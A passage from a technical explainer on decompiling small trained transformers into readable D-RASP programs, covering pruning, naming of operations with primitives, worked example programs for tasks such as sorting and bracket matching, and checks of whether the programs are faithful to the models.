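1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(a1)
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Line 1 averages the tokens. The empty list `s=[]` means that no `select` lines remain, so every position gets the same weight. For "banana", the input is a start marker, the six letters and a separator, and the model answers at the separator. Of these eight tokens, three are "a", two are "n" and one is "b", so `a1` contains the shares 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8, plus 1/8 each for the start marker and the separator.

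Line 2 uses a matrix to turn these shares into output scores. The matrix is diagonal, so each token's share contributes only to that token's own score, as Aleksandra Bakalova explains in a June 2026 blog post on the method. If the diagonal entries were all 40, "a" would score 15, "n" 10, and "b" and the markers 5 each.

Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, giving "a" about 99% in this example. On longer inputs, one extra occurrence of a letter changes its share less, so the probabilities of two nearly equally common letters move closer together. But the most frequent letter still has the highest score, and match accuracy depends only on which token ranks first.

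None of the three lines refers to a position or to the length of the input. Pruning has removed the contributions of `pos`, the MLPs and the direct path from the current token to the output. The result for the four-layer model is more striking, because that model could have implemented a much more complicated method, yet a single round of averaging reproduces at least 90% of its answers.

The three lines also don't show where in the network the averaging happens. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten models, but all ten produced the same program. Some of these differences are only in which head performs an operation, and others disappear when Huang and colleagues replace the remaining operations with primitives.

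### How much agreement to require

When a model's pruning runs are plotted by match accuracy and number of lines, the useful runs lie on a curve along which a shorter program always has lower match accuracy. To trace this curve in *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues first measure the accuracy of a model with no attention or MLPs, which can use only the current token and position. They divide the range from this baseline to perfect agreement into ten intervals and search for values of *λ* that give a result in each. From the runs that no other run beats on both size and accuracy, they pick several and continue each through the later stages with a range of new values of *λ*. They also provide an online viewer in which readers can compare the programs from different runs on a model's curve.

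The published program is the shortest one with a match accuracy of at least 0.9. If no run reaches 0.9, the attempt counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold "based on common sense". Its exact value often makes little difference to the program. For 10 of 21 models, every run above the threshold produced the published program, and for 17 of the 21, every such run kept either a subset or a superset of the published program's connections.

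A match requires agreement at every scored position, so the threshold is much stricter for tasks with longer answers. The most-frequent-token task has a single-token answer, so a match accuracy of 0.9 allows the program to give a different answer for one input in ten. With a 75-token answer, the same accuracy would require agreement on about 99.86% of tokens, if disagreements were independent.

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but they prune and measure match accuracy on inputs of up to 150. The program therefore has to reproduce the model's behaviour on long inputs too, including its errors, which it must do to explain that behaviour. But the gates and constants are also fitted on these long inputs, so agreement there does not test a prediction made from short inputs alone.

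It also makes the task harder for models that fail on long inputs, since their errors may follow no simple pattern. To see how much this matters, Huang and colleagues took six models that got at least 99.4% of short inputs right but did badly on the longest ones, and pruned them again using only inputs of up to 50 tokens. This made three of the six decompilable. For the other three, match accuracy was still close to zero once layer normalisation was made linear.

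Among the models that could be decompiled, average match accuracy was:

| After | Average match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stage 1: connections, with linear layer normalisation | 93% |
| Stage 2: paths and split MLPs | 93% |
| Stage 3: query-key products | 95% |
| Replacing operations with primitives | 95% |

Agreement with the unpruned model starts at 100%, so the first stage accounts for the whole drop. Later stages can recover some agreement, perhaps because they fit new constants. For example, a model of the bounded Dyck language with a maximum depth of 12 was slightly below the 0.9 threshold after stage 1 but passed it later. The averages are a poor measure of how well the method works in general because they leave out the models on which it failed. They also partly reflect the preference for the shortest acceptable program over a longer one that agrees more often.

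### How the program differs from a circuit

Apart from the change to layer normalisation, Stage 1 is ordinary circuit discovery. Li and Janson used the same kind of gates to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small for naming the recipient in a sentence. The circuit has 385 of the model's 32,491 connections. An earlier method, which tested connections one by one, needed about twice as many for a comparable divergence.

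A circuit shows which components need to communicate, but not what they compute. A connection between two heads might carry an average of tokens, an average of positions or the output of an MLP, and a component-level circuit doesn't distinguish between them. The later stages separate these variables and attach an operation to each, so a reader can run and inspect the program line by line.

Huang and colleagues use the copying of distinct tokens to illustrate why a circuit is usually tied to one input length. The earlier occurrence of the current token could be anywhere in the input, so a circuit that treats each position separately needs a connection from every position to the output, and longer inputs need more connections. In the program, a single `aggregate` line covers all these cases because its `select` condition finds the right position at any input length.

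The contrast is weaker for circuits like those of Li and Janson, which keep or cut each connection at all positions at once and so are not tied to one length by their notation. Their circuit applies to one type of sentence because Li and Janson measured the model's behaviour only on sentences of that type. Huang and colleagues could draw inputs from the whole range that each task allows, up to 150 tokens, so their programs are general partly because of the inputs chosen and partly because of the language the programs are written in.

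## Naming the remaining operations and reading the program

Pruning can reduce a program to a few lines, but these lines still contain numbers learned in training. A `select` line may have a matrix with more than a hundred rows, and an elementwise operation is still a small neural network. Huang and colleagues try to replace each such matrix and network with a primitive, a simple named operation from a fixed library. Where no primitive fits, they simplify the numbers as far as they can, and a person has to read what remains.

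Names also matter for length generalisation, because a learned table for looking one position back has no entries beyond position *T*. The primitive `k == q-1`, where `k` is the key position and `q` is the query position, defines the same operation for inputs of any length.

### Primitives for matrices

For the matrices in `select` lines, the library contains these primitives:

| Primitive | Effect |
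|---|---|
| Zeros | gives every position the same score |
| Diagonal, `k == q` | favours keys equal to the query |
| Shifted diagonal, `k == q-1` or `k == q-2` | favours the position one or two places back |
| Every second or every third | favours positions at regular intervals |
| To a marker | favours the start marker or the separator |
| Rising or falling scores | favours the last or the first of the possible keys |

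A `project` line has fewer options: zeros, a matrix that always favours the end marker, and the diagonal, which adds each token's entry only to that token's own score.

The entries in all these matrices are multiples of 10,000. Softmax gives practically no weight to a position whose score is 10,000 below the highest, so a named `select` line works almost exactly like the true-or-false selection of the original RASP. The translation into D-RASP was exact because it kept the graded weights. Naming rounds them, but only where the program's answers stay largely the same.

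The procedure replaces one matrix at a time, starting from the lowest layer. It tries the primitives in a fixed order, beginning with zeros, and accepts the first that keeps match accuracy to at least 0.95 times the pruned program's level. The start, separator and end markers often need their own rule, so when a variable has one entry per token, the procedure chooses one primitive for ordinary tokens and another for the markers. The listings show the markers' primitive as `special_op`.

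If no primitive passes, the matrix keeps its learned numbers. The procedure then trains all such matrices together so that they become easier to read. It first penalises large entries and then penalises distance from the nearest whole number:

$$\ell + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1 \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \ell + \lambda \lVert A - \mathrm{round}(A) \rVert_1$$

Here *A* stands for the entries of all the remaining matrices, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute values. The first penalty pushes entries towards zero unless the answers depend on them, and the second turns most of the others into integers. If average match accuracy over ten steps falls below 0.91 times the pruned program's level, the procedure stops training and returns to the last version above that limit. It then rounds each matrix completely if the accuracy allows.

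Huang and colleagues describe ℓ at this stage as the original task loss, which rewards correct answers, whereas the loss during pruning measured disagreement with the model. Only the limit on match accuracy now keeps the program close to the model, so the program may correct some of the model's mistakes.

### Primitives for MLPs

An MLP needs a different library because it can apply functions that no matrix can. The next table shows the primitives for MLPs with a single input. The example input contains the shares of "1", "0" and the start marker in a string (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1).

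| Primitive | What it does | Result for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No operation | returns the input | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Sharpen | raises each entry to a power (here 2) and rescales them to sum to 1 | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) |
| Harden | turns the largest entry into 1 and the others into 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Compare 0s and 1s | indicates "more 1s", "more 0s" or "equal" (here with exponent 0.05) | (0.94, 0, 0.06) |
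| Is pure | marks an entry above a threshold (here 0.7), or "none" in an extra last entry | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

MLPs with several inputs have two primitives. One keeps a single input and ignores the rest. The other, the Cartesian product, creates one entry for every combination of input entries, such as "current token 3 and previous token 7".

We can't compare a primitive with an MLP directly, because the MLP's output is as wide as the model's residual stream and its individual numbers have no meaning. The procedure therefore also looks for a matrix *C* that translates the primitive's output into the MLP's:

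1. It collects 20,000 examples of the variable *x* that enters the MLP and the vector *v* that leaves it, omitting outputs that have no influence on the prediction.
2. For each primitive *f*, it computes *w* = *f*(*x*) and finds the *C* that brings *Cw* closest to *v* in total squared error:

$$\min_C \sum_i \lVert v_i - C\,w_i \rVert^2$$

3. It runs the model with *Cw* in place of the MLP's output and measures match accuracy.

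The second step is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. If the procedure accepts the primitive, later matrices absorb *C*, and *w*, whose entries have a known meaning, replaces *v* as a variable.

The procedure tests "no operation" first and accepts it if match accuracy exceeds 0.92, because the MLP is then close enough to a linear map to be merged into the surrounding matrices. Otherwise, the procedure picks the primitive with the highest match accuracy, giving "no operation" a bonus of 0.01. If no primitive reaches 0.9, the MLP stays unnamed. Any later MLP on the same path also stays unnamed, since its input no longer has a known meaning.

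The size of the squared error does not affect the decision. A name therefore means that the primitive is good enough to reproduce the answers, but the network itself may compute something more complicated.

In the published programs, primitives replace 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations, so a human still has to interpret most operations. An operation without a primitive can still be readable, because the library is small and its rules are strict. In one program for copying a string in reverse, several learned matrices look much like primitives, but only one met the criteria for replacement. Huang and colleagues suggest that the program treats the markers in a way that no primitive captures. They also exclude shifted diagonals from `project` lines because, they argue, tokens have no natural order. Tokens in the counting task do have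 an order, and the matrix that turns each number into the next is plainly a shifted diagonal, but the library has no `project` primitive for it.

### Reading an MLP without a name

When no primitive fits an MLP, a person can still compare its inputs with the effect of its output. The inputs are usually already readable, for example as shares of each token. The effect depends on where the output goes next.

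If the MLP's output goes to a `project` line, possibly through attention heads, the procedure multiplies it by each head's value matrix and then by the model's final matrix to get a score for every token. Plots then show which inputs give a particular token its highest and lowest scores. In the listing, the new elementwise operation includes all these matrices, so the `project` line after it is a diagonal by construction.

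If the output goes to a `select` line, the procedure computes attention scores for many query-key pairs and shows which score highest. It groups similar queries so a reader has fewer cases to compare.

The logit lens, a popular shortcut, multiplies any intermediate signal directly by the final matrix. Huang and colleagues object that a signal may affect the answer only after an attention head has transformed it. In that case, the logit lens shows a side effect on the output and misses the signal's main contribution. Their method follows the connections that remain after pruning, so it applies the right matrices in the right order.

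Their reading is invalid when an unnamed MLP's output passes through an attention head that mixes several positions and then through another MLP. Suppose the second MLP returns 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the head averages the values 1, 0 and 0. The second MLP receives 1/3 and returns 0. But if we trace the three values separately, the 1 produces an output of 1 and appears to contribute to the answer, although it has no effect. The reading is valid only if each position takes its value from a single other position, so that the head passes it on unmixed. The software prints a warning when this condition fails.

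Even a valid reading is a person's summary of sample inputs. Match accuracy tests the MLP itself, not whether the summary describes it correctly.

### Copying without repeats

For copying a string of distinct tokens, the extracted program is as follows (this listing and the next two use descriptive variable names):

```
1. look_back = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. previous = aggregate(s=look_back, v=token)
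3. match = select(q=token, k=previous, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==start))
4. found = aggregate(s=match, v=token)
5. scores = project(inp=found, op=(inp==out), special_op=zeros)
6. end_bonus = project(op=i)
7. prediction = softmax(scores+end_bonus)
```

Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at every position. For the input 14 23 6 9, this gives:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
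| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
| `previous` | start | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

The start marker has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself.

Line 3 uses the current token as the query and matches it to the position where `previous` equals it, just after the token's earlier occurrence. Line 4 retrieves the token at that position. As an exception, the separator matches positions where `previous` is the start marker.

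| Current token | Position that matches | Token retrieved | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0 and 1 | start marker and 14, half each | 14 |
| 14 | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| 23 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | separator | end marker |

In the first row, the half share of the start marker does not change the answer, because line 5 gives markers a score of zero. The same rule makes the program stop in the last row. There it retrieves only the separator, so line 5 favours no token, and the small constant that line 6 always adds for the end marker decides the answer. In the earlier rows, line 5 contributes thousands of points, so the constant makes no difference.

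This is an induction head, the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues expected for this task. If a token repeats, as in 14 23 14 9, the program would give 23 and 9 equal scores after writing 14. No line of the program depends on the string's length when every token is different.

### Sorting

The sorting program has five lines:

```
1. next_larger = select(q=token, k=token, op=a)
2. mixture = aggregate(s=next_larger, v=token)
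3. choice = element_wise_op(mixture)
4. scores = project(inp=choice, op=(inp==out))
5. prediction = softmax(scores)
```

No primitive fits the matrix in line 1 or the MLP in line 3, but both are readable. In the matrix, the score is highest for keys slightly larger than the query and falls as the keys get larger still. The row for the separator favours the smallest number. Each number that the model has just written therefore attends most to the next larger number in the input. For the input 10 15 4 9:

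| Current token | Larger numbers in the input | Most attention on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | (special row) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | nothing in particular | end marker |

The attention is often split among several entries. In one published sample, the largest share is 0.56 and the next is 0.21. Line 3 instead selects only the entry with the largest share.

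The same line also stops the program. Keys that are no larger than the query have nearly equal scores, so when the query is 15, attention spreads over the whole context. If it were exactly even, each of the four numbers would get a share of 0.2, because each has appeared twice, and the start marker and separator would get 0.1 each. When no number stands out and the start marker has a noticeable share, the MLP favours the end marker.

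This may be why "harden" failed as a name for the MLP, although Huang and colleagues describe the MLP's effect as hardening. The primitive always picks the largest entry, even when the mixture is nearly uniform, so it can't reliably indicate that the list is finished.

The method needs only one layer, because the model writes the sorted list one number at a time and can use each number to find the next. It has nothing in common with the RASP program of Weiss and colleagues, which finds each token's place by counting the smaller tokens. The method's matrix covers a fixed set of 150 numbers. Longer lists of these numbers pose no new problem in principle, but the program would have no entry for a number outside the set.

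### Nested brackets up to depth four

In the bounded Dyck language of depth four, "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and no more than four may be open at once. At each step, the model has to list every symbol that may come next. The program is:

```
1. shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores = project(inp=allowed, op=(inp==out))
4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)
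```

Line 1 averages all tokens so far, which gives the shares *p<sub>a</sub>*, *p<sub>b</sub>* and *p<sub>s</sub>* of "a", "b" and the start marker. The rules of the language concern the current depth, the number of a's minus the number of b's, and shares alone don't determine a count. As in the histogram program, the start marker solves this problem. It occurs exactly once, so dividing by its share turns the other shares back into counts:

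$$\text{depth} = \#a - \#b = \frac{p_a - p_b}{p_s}$$

Another "a" may follow if the depth is below four, a "b" may follow if at least one bracket is open, and the string may end if none is. In terms of the shares:

- "a" may follow if *p<sub>a</sub>* − *p<sub>b</sub>* < 4*p<sub>s</sub>*
- "b" may follow if *p<sub>a</sub>* > *p<sub>b</sub>*
- the string may end if *p<sub>a</sub>* = *p<sub>b</sub>*

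The MLP in line 2 has no name, but its outputs follow these rules. A positive score means that the symbol may come next. The scores below are from the published samples, with a string added that produces each set of shares:

| String so far | *p<sub>a</sub>*, *p<sub>b</sub>*, *p<sub>s</sub>* | Depth | Score for "a" | Score for "b" | Score for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 270.4 | −95.6 | 246.6 |
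| a | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 1 | 52.3 | 17.9 | −20.8 |
| aab | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 32.9 | 10.3 | −12.5 |
| ab | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 83.4 | −32.7 | 79.6 |
| aaaa | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 4 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 |
| aaaaba | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 | 4 | −7.4 | 6.4 | −9.1 |

The strings "ab" and "ba" have the same shares, although "ba" is invalid. This causes no problem, because at the empty string the program has already ruled out "b" as the first symbol.

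As rules about exact fractions, the three inequalities are correct at every length. The MLP only approximates them, and longer strings leave it less room for error. With 150 symbols and the start marker, one step in depth changes *p<sub>a</sub>* − *p<sub>b</sub>* by 1/151, or less than 0.007. In a sample where the start marker's share is 0.01, the score for "a" is only 2.7. The model still got 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens completely right. (The models for depths 2 and 12 use more complicated variants that give "a" and "b" unequal attention.)

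### Shorter accounts of other programs

**Counting.** To count from 14 to 19, a one-layer program uses a `project` line whose matrix maps each number to the next. This handles every step except the first and the last. At the separator, attention heads attend more to the smaller of the two numbers in the prompt, so the program writes 14. At every later step, they attend more to numbers larger than the current one. At 19 there are none, and the output of an unnamed MLP makes the end marker score higher than 20. Two heads do nearly the same job, neither perfectly, and seem to compensate for each other's errors. This program is from a different one-layer model than the one that failed on long inputs.

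A two-layer counting model yields a similar program. The increment works the same way, but the stopping rule takes more lines, including a second round of attention that uses the first MLP's output.

In the **interleaved majority** task, the input mixes three strings of bits, taking one bit from each in turn, and the model has to give the majority bit of each string. The program from a four-layer model has seven lines. At the separator, it averages the first string's tokens, which occupy every third position. It does the same for the second string at the next position and for the third string at the one after that. An MLP picks the more frequent bit each time.

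After the third answer, the current position is exactly three places after the separator, so the separator is now among the selected positions. When the separator receives a large share of the attention, the MLP favours the end marker.

The program from a two-layer model for the same task has about 20 lines. It also averages every third position, but adds a second average over nearly all positions, which Huang and colleagues think may act as a correction. Two other lines depend on position and partly cancel each other out.

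**Copying with unique bigrams.** In this task, single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not. For the string 3 7 3 9, a model that has written 3 7 3 must write 9 next. The program has to find the token after "7 3", because both 7 and 9 follow a 3.

Huang and colleagues extracted two solutions from the same training run. In the first, from step 3,300, every position stores the two tokens before it. One `select` line gives a high score to positions right after a 3, and another gives a high score to positions two places after a 7. The scores are added together, and only the 9, which follows a 7 and then a 3, gets both. The final model uses an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable, then compares these combinations in a single `select` line. For an alphabet of 16, the variable has 4,096 entries.

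Both models got more than 99% of the longest inputs right, even though further training had replaced a simpler mechanism with one that depends more on the MLP. An extracted program describes the model at one point in training, and good results on long inputs did not require this particular mechanism.

**Simple formal languages.** The programs for some languages don't use attention. For strings of a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, with at least one of each, a single matrix lists which symbols may follow the current one. For strings made up of an even number of a's, the program retrieves the position of the start marker, and an unnamed MLP compares it with the current position. The string may end at every second position. The program needs both positions because random offsets in training can put the start marker at any position.

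### What naming costs

The average match accuracy, 95% both before and after naming, hides large changes in both directions. Of the 22 published programs, seven lost match accuracy (to two decimal places), six gained and nine stayed the same. These are some of the largest changes:

| Program | Match accuracy before | Match accuracy after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
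| Interleaved majority, two layers | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Counting, two layers | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Sorting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Copying with unique bigrams, final model | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Copying without repeats | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Bounded Dyck, depth 12 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Gains are possible because an exact primitive can remove small errors that pruning introduced, and because training the remaining matrices rewards correct answers. However, the figures for copying without repeats look inconsistent. The original model is right on more than 99% of inputs in every length range, and each input has only one right answer. If the named program is right on nearly all inputs, it should agree with the model on about 99% of them, not 94%.

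After naming, two programs fall below the 0.9 threshold. Huang and colleagues judge success after pruning and before naming, so both models count as successes by their procedure. The interleaved-majority model has a sufficient sub-program with a match accuracy of 0.92, but it contains the learned numbers. Its named version gives a different output from the model on one input in five, and the counting model's named version does so on about one in seven.

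The acceptance rules allow this because they are relative. A pruned program with an accuracy of 0.92 can fall to 0.91 times that level, or about 0.84, without triggering a stop. This limit alone does not fully explain the fall to 0.80. A fixed minimum of 0.9 after the last step would have forced the procedure to keep more of the learned numbers.

Aleksandra Bakalova writes in her blog post on the method that the four programs she presents, including the sorting program, retain more than 90% of the original model's performance. The sorting program's published match accuracy of 0.90 is rounded, so the true figure could be just above or just below that threshold.

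The conclusion that some trained models contain readable programs still holds for both tasks. After naming, the four-layer model for interleaved majority keeps a match accuracy of 0.97, and the one-layer counting program rises from 0.90 to 0.92. For the two models below the threshold, the named program is a useful summary of the method, but predictions about individual answers should come from the pruned version with its learned matrices.

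## Checking that the program is faithful to the model

A program can give the same answers as a model and still reach them in a different way. Take XOR, the function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One procedure checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second:

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b) \qquad\qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

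The two procedures agree on all four possible inputs, so we can't determine which one a network uses by testing its outputs. Huang and colleagues call a program causally faithful if its match accuracy is at least 0.9. This criterion compares only outputs, and it is an incomplete test even of those.

### What match accuracy can miss

Pruning fits gates and constants to the model's outputs, so they might work only on the inputs used for fitting. Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy on random samples, which are nearly always new when inputs are long. The first stage also has little capacity to memorise inputs. For the four-layer model that finds the most frequent token, it fits about 6,200 numbers: 532 gates, 53 replacements for the variance in layer normalisation, and 22 constant vectors of 256 numbers each. Each fitting step uses ten different inputs, and a run can have up to 5,000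 steps. The later stages have more capacity to memorise because they also fit new MLPs and matrices.

A single accuracy figure can still hide a failure at particular lengths. For most tasks, the input lengths are spread evenly up to 150 tokens, so a program that disagreed with the model on every input longer than 135 tokens would still score about 0.9. A program that agreed on every input up to 100 tokens and disagreed on 30% of the longer ones would also score about 0.9. Reporting match accuracy separately for each length range, as Huang and colleagues do for the models' task accuracy, would reveal both problems.

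Random inputs also rarely contain the hardest cases. One of the formal languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. (This is the earlier example of a task that C-RASP cannot express, with different letters.) The model for this language got 100% of strings right in every length range, but Huang and colleagues suggest that a deliberately difficult test set might have exposed errors. If the three symbols are equally likely, the ten symbols before a given position are all 2s only once in 59,049 cases, so the symbol that determines the answer is rarely far back.

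A readable program makes such cases easier to find. The program for brackets nested up to four deep has the least room for error on long strings whose depth keeps moving between three and four, where each bracket changes which symbols may follow. Shared mistakes on those strings would be stronger evidence that the program is faithful to the model than agreement on typical strings.

### Interchange interventions

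We have to change something inside the network to tell the two XOR procedures apart. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the model on both, then run it on the base again with one internal value copied from the source run. We make the same swap in the program to predict the model's answer.

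Suppose the base is 00 and the source is 11, and we copy the value of "a or b" from the source into the base, changing it from 0 to 1. In the first procedure, "not both" is still 1 from the base, so the answer becomes 1, although the correct answer for both inputs is 0. In the second procedure, both intermediate values are 0 for both inputs, so swapping either has no effect.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the program agree after the swap. *PLOT* (2026) still uses this definition. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as a graded measure of faithfulness, but points out that the underlying theory does not specify which interventions to test. A perfect score therefore shows agreement only on the variables and input pairs that researchers chose to test.

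The program for copying distinct tokens shows how this would work in D-RASP. Let the base be 14 23 6 9 and the source 14 6 23 9, and copy the variable `previous`:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token in the base | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
| `previous` from the base | start | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| `previous` from the source | start | start | 14 | 6 | 23 | 9 |

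After writing 23, the program looks for a position where `previous` is 23. This is normally position 3, which holds a 6. After the swap it is position 4, so the program writes 9. If the model works the same way, it should also write 9 when we swap the output of the attention head that stores the previous tokens.

In D-RASP, we know where to make the swap because each variable belongs to a known path through the model. Other methods have to search for the place. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested 14 variables in each of 11 layers of the language model BERT, in 154 experiments that took 1.15 hours each on average. Later methods use gradient descent to find a combination of neurons that represents a variable. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such searches can create "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*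 (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how they trained and evaluated their examples.

An interchange intervention on the unpruned model could reveal redundancy that match accuracy misses. Suppose two heads both store the previous token, either one is enough, and pruning deletes one of them. If we then swap the output of the head that pruning kept, the program's answer changes, say from 6 to 9, but the full model still gets the original value from the other head and may still write 6. The program and the model would work differently even though they agree on every ordinary input.

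### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A program that agrees with the model on familiar inputs may not agree with it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. They were perfect on familiar bracket patterns filled with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

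The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer. They collected its queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the four directions that accounted for most of the variation. On familiar patterns, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, which the original solved almost perfectly, their predictions diverged considerably. The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the model needed for new patterns.

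A different simplification erred in the other direction, making the model appear to generalise better than it does. When the researchers gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java, the training language, and to as low as 61% in unseen languages. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code.

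D-RASP programs are less prone to the first kind of error, at least up to 150 tokens. Friedman and colleagues suggest that also fitting a simplification on unfamiliar inputs might reduce the gap in some cases. Huang and colleagues do this by fitting their programs on long inputs too, which leaves no lengths outside the fitting data on which to test a prediction.

Huang and colleagues fitted three programs only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, for models that fail on long ones. The programs did not match the models on longer inputs, where layer normalisation became important. These programs are illusions of the kind that Friedman and colleagues describe. Repeating the experiment on models that do generalise would be very informative, because agreement between 51 and 150 tokens would show that a program can predict a model's behaviour at lengths the program was not fitted on.

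The second risk comes from naming, because the `select` primitives give almost all the attention to the matching positions. Suppose a model's head scores the right position 5 points above all the others. That position gets an attention weight of 0.75 when there are 50 positions, 0.50 when there are 150, and 0.13 when there are 1,000. The primitive's weight stays close to 1 at all three lengths, so the named program could still be correct on 1,000 tokens when the model is not.

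### Different networks, different solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, warn against explaining a network by looking at its parts in isolation. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. Earlier work had suggested that such models attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Most of the models did not show this pattern, although all were at least 97% accurate on strings of the training lengths.

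To measure the variety, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention on the same string of 16 brackets. They added up the squared differences between the attention weights of two models. The average was 2.20 for models with position embeddings and 2.27 for models without them. For random patterns, it was 2.85. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only the type and depth of each bracket, the average fell to 0.24.

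They also prove that a transformer with completely even attention can handle brackets of any type at any length. The D-RASP program for brackets up to depth four uses even attention too. We could learn nothing about brackets from a plot of that attention, but the program also includes the next step, in which an MLP compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. With only one type of bracket, the model only needs to track depth. So the warning about isolated parts applies much less to a program that covers the whole computation.

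The various solutions do share a property. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a class of two-layer transformers, a matched pair of brackets must have no effect on later predictions. The rule in the D-RASP program has this property because inserting "ab" raises both counts by one, which keeps their difference the same. Researchers can test for it in both a model and a program, whatever the attention patterns look like.

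Another theorem in the paper is more worrying for methods based on pruning. Setting some of a random transformer's weights to zero is enough, with high probability, to make it closely approximate any given transformer, provided the random one has four times as many layers and enough extra width. Pruning can therefore create a mechanism that the unpruned network never used.

The proof does not carry over to the method of Huang and colleagues, which can only cut whole connections. But their method also fits constants and new MLPs, so the concern remains. The six models that solve short inputs but fail on long ones provide a partial check. Five of them had learned counting or a form of copying for which another model yielded a short program. If the method could extract a program from any network that gives the right answers, it should have succeeded on those five. Even on short inputs alone,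 it failed on three of the six, so it failed on at least two of the five. Making layer normalisation linear was enough by itself to destroy the match in these failures, so they show that the whole procedure is selective, but not that pruning alone is.

### Several explanations of one network

Wen and colleagues compared different networks, but a single network can also have several explanations that pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR perfectly. They examined it in two ways. The first was to find a part of the network that reproduces its answers and then interpret that part. The second was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out.

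Neither way gave a unique result. Many different parts of the network computed XOR without error, and the neurons in a single part had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two algorithms for XOR, and both reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy in the same network, each in several places. This is possible because a swap tests an algorithm at chosen neurons, so one set of neurons can pass the test for one algorithm while another set passes it for the other.

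How far this applies to D-RASP depends on the kind of ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Huang and colleagues treat these as the same program, because a D-RASP program does not record which head performs an operation. The variables are also less open to interpretation, since an average of `token` has a fixed meaning. Most of the remaining ambiguity is in the MLPs, where several primitives may reproduce the answers well enough and the procedure has to choose one.

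XOR has only four inputs, which put few constraints on an explanation. Strings of up to 150 tokens put far more, but no one can check all 2<sup>532</sup> ways of pruning a four-layer model, so there could be a rival program that no one has found. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters, since an explanation might only need to predict the network's behaviour or help control it. For length generalisation, it matters if two programs agree up to 150 tokens but differ at 500.

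### How stable the extracted programs are

We can look for rival programs by extracting more than once. Of the 21 models whose pruning runs Huang and colleagues compared, 10 gave the same program every time. For 17, including those 10, each run's connections were a subset or superset of the published ones, so the runs differed only in how much detail they kept and did not conflict. For the other four, at least one acceptable run dropped some of the published connections and kept some that the published program lacks.

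However, the runs are not independent, because many of the final programs start from the same first-stage network. Any bias in the method also affects every run.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten models for each of eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. The next table leaves out counting, where only one model yielded a program. The last column gives the average correlation between corresponding matrices in models that kept the same connections, where the researchers could calculate it.

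| Task | Models that yielded a program | Different sets of connections | Different programs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 7 | 1 | – |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
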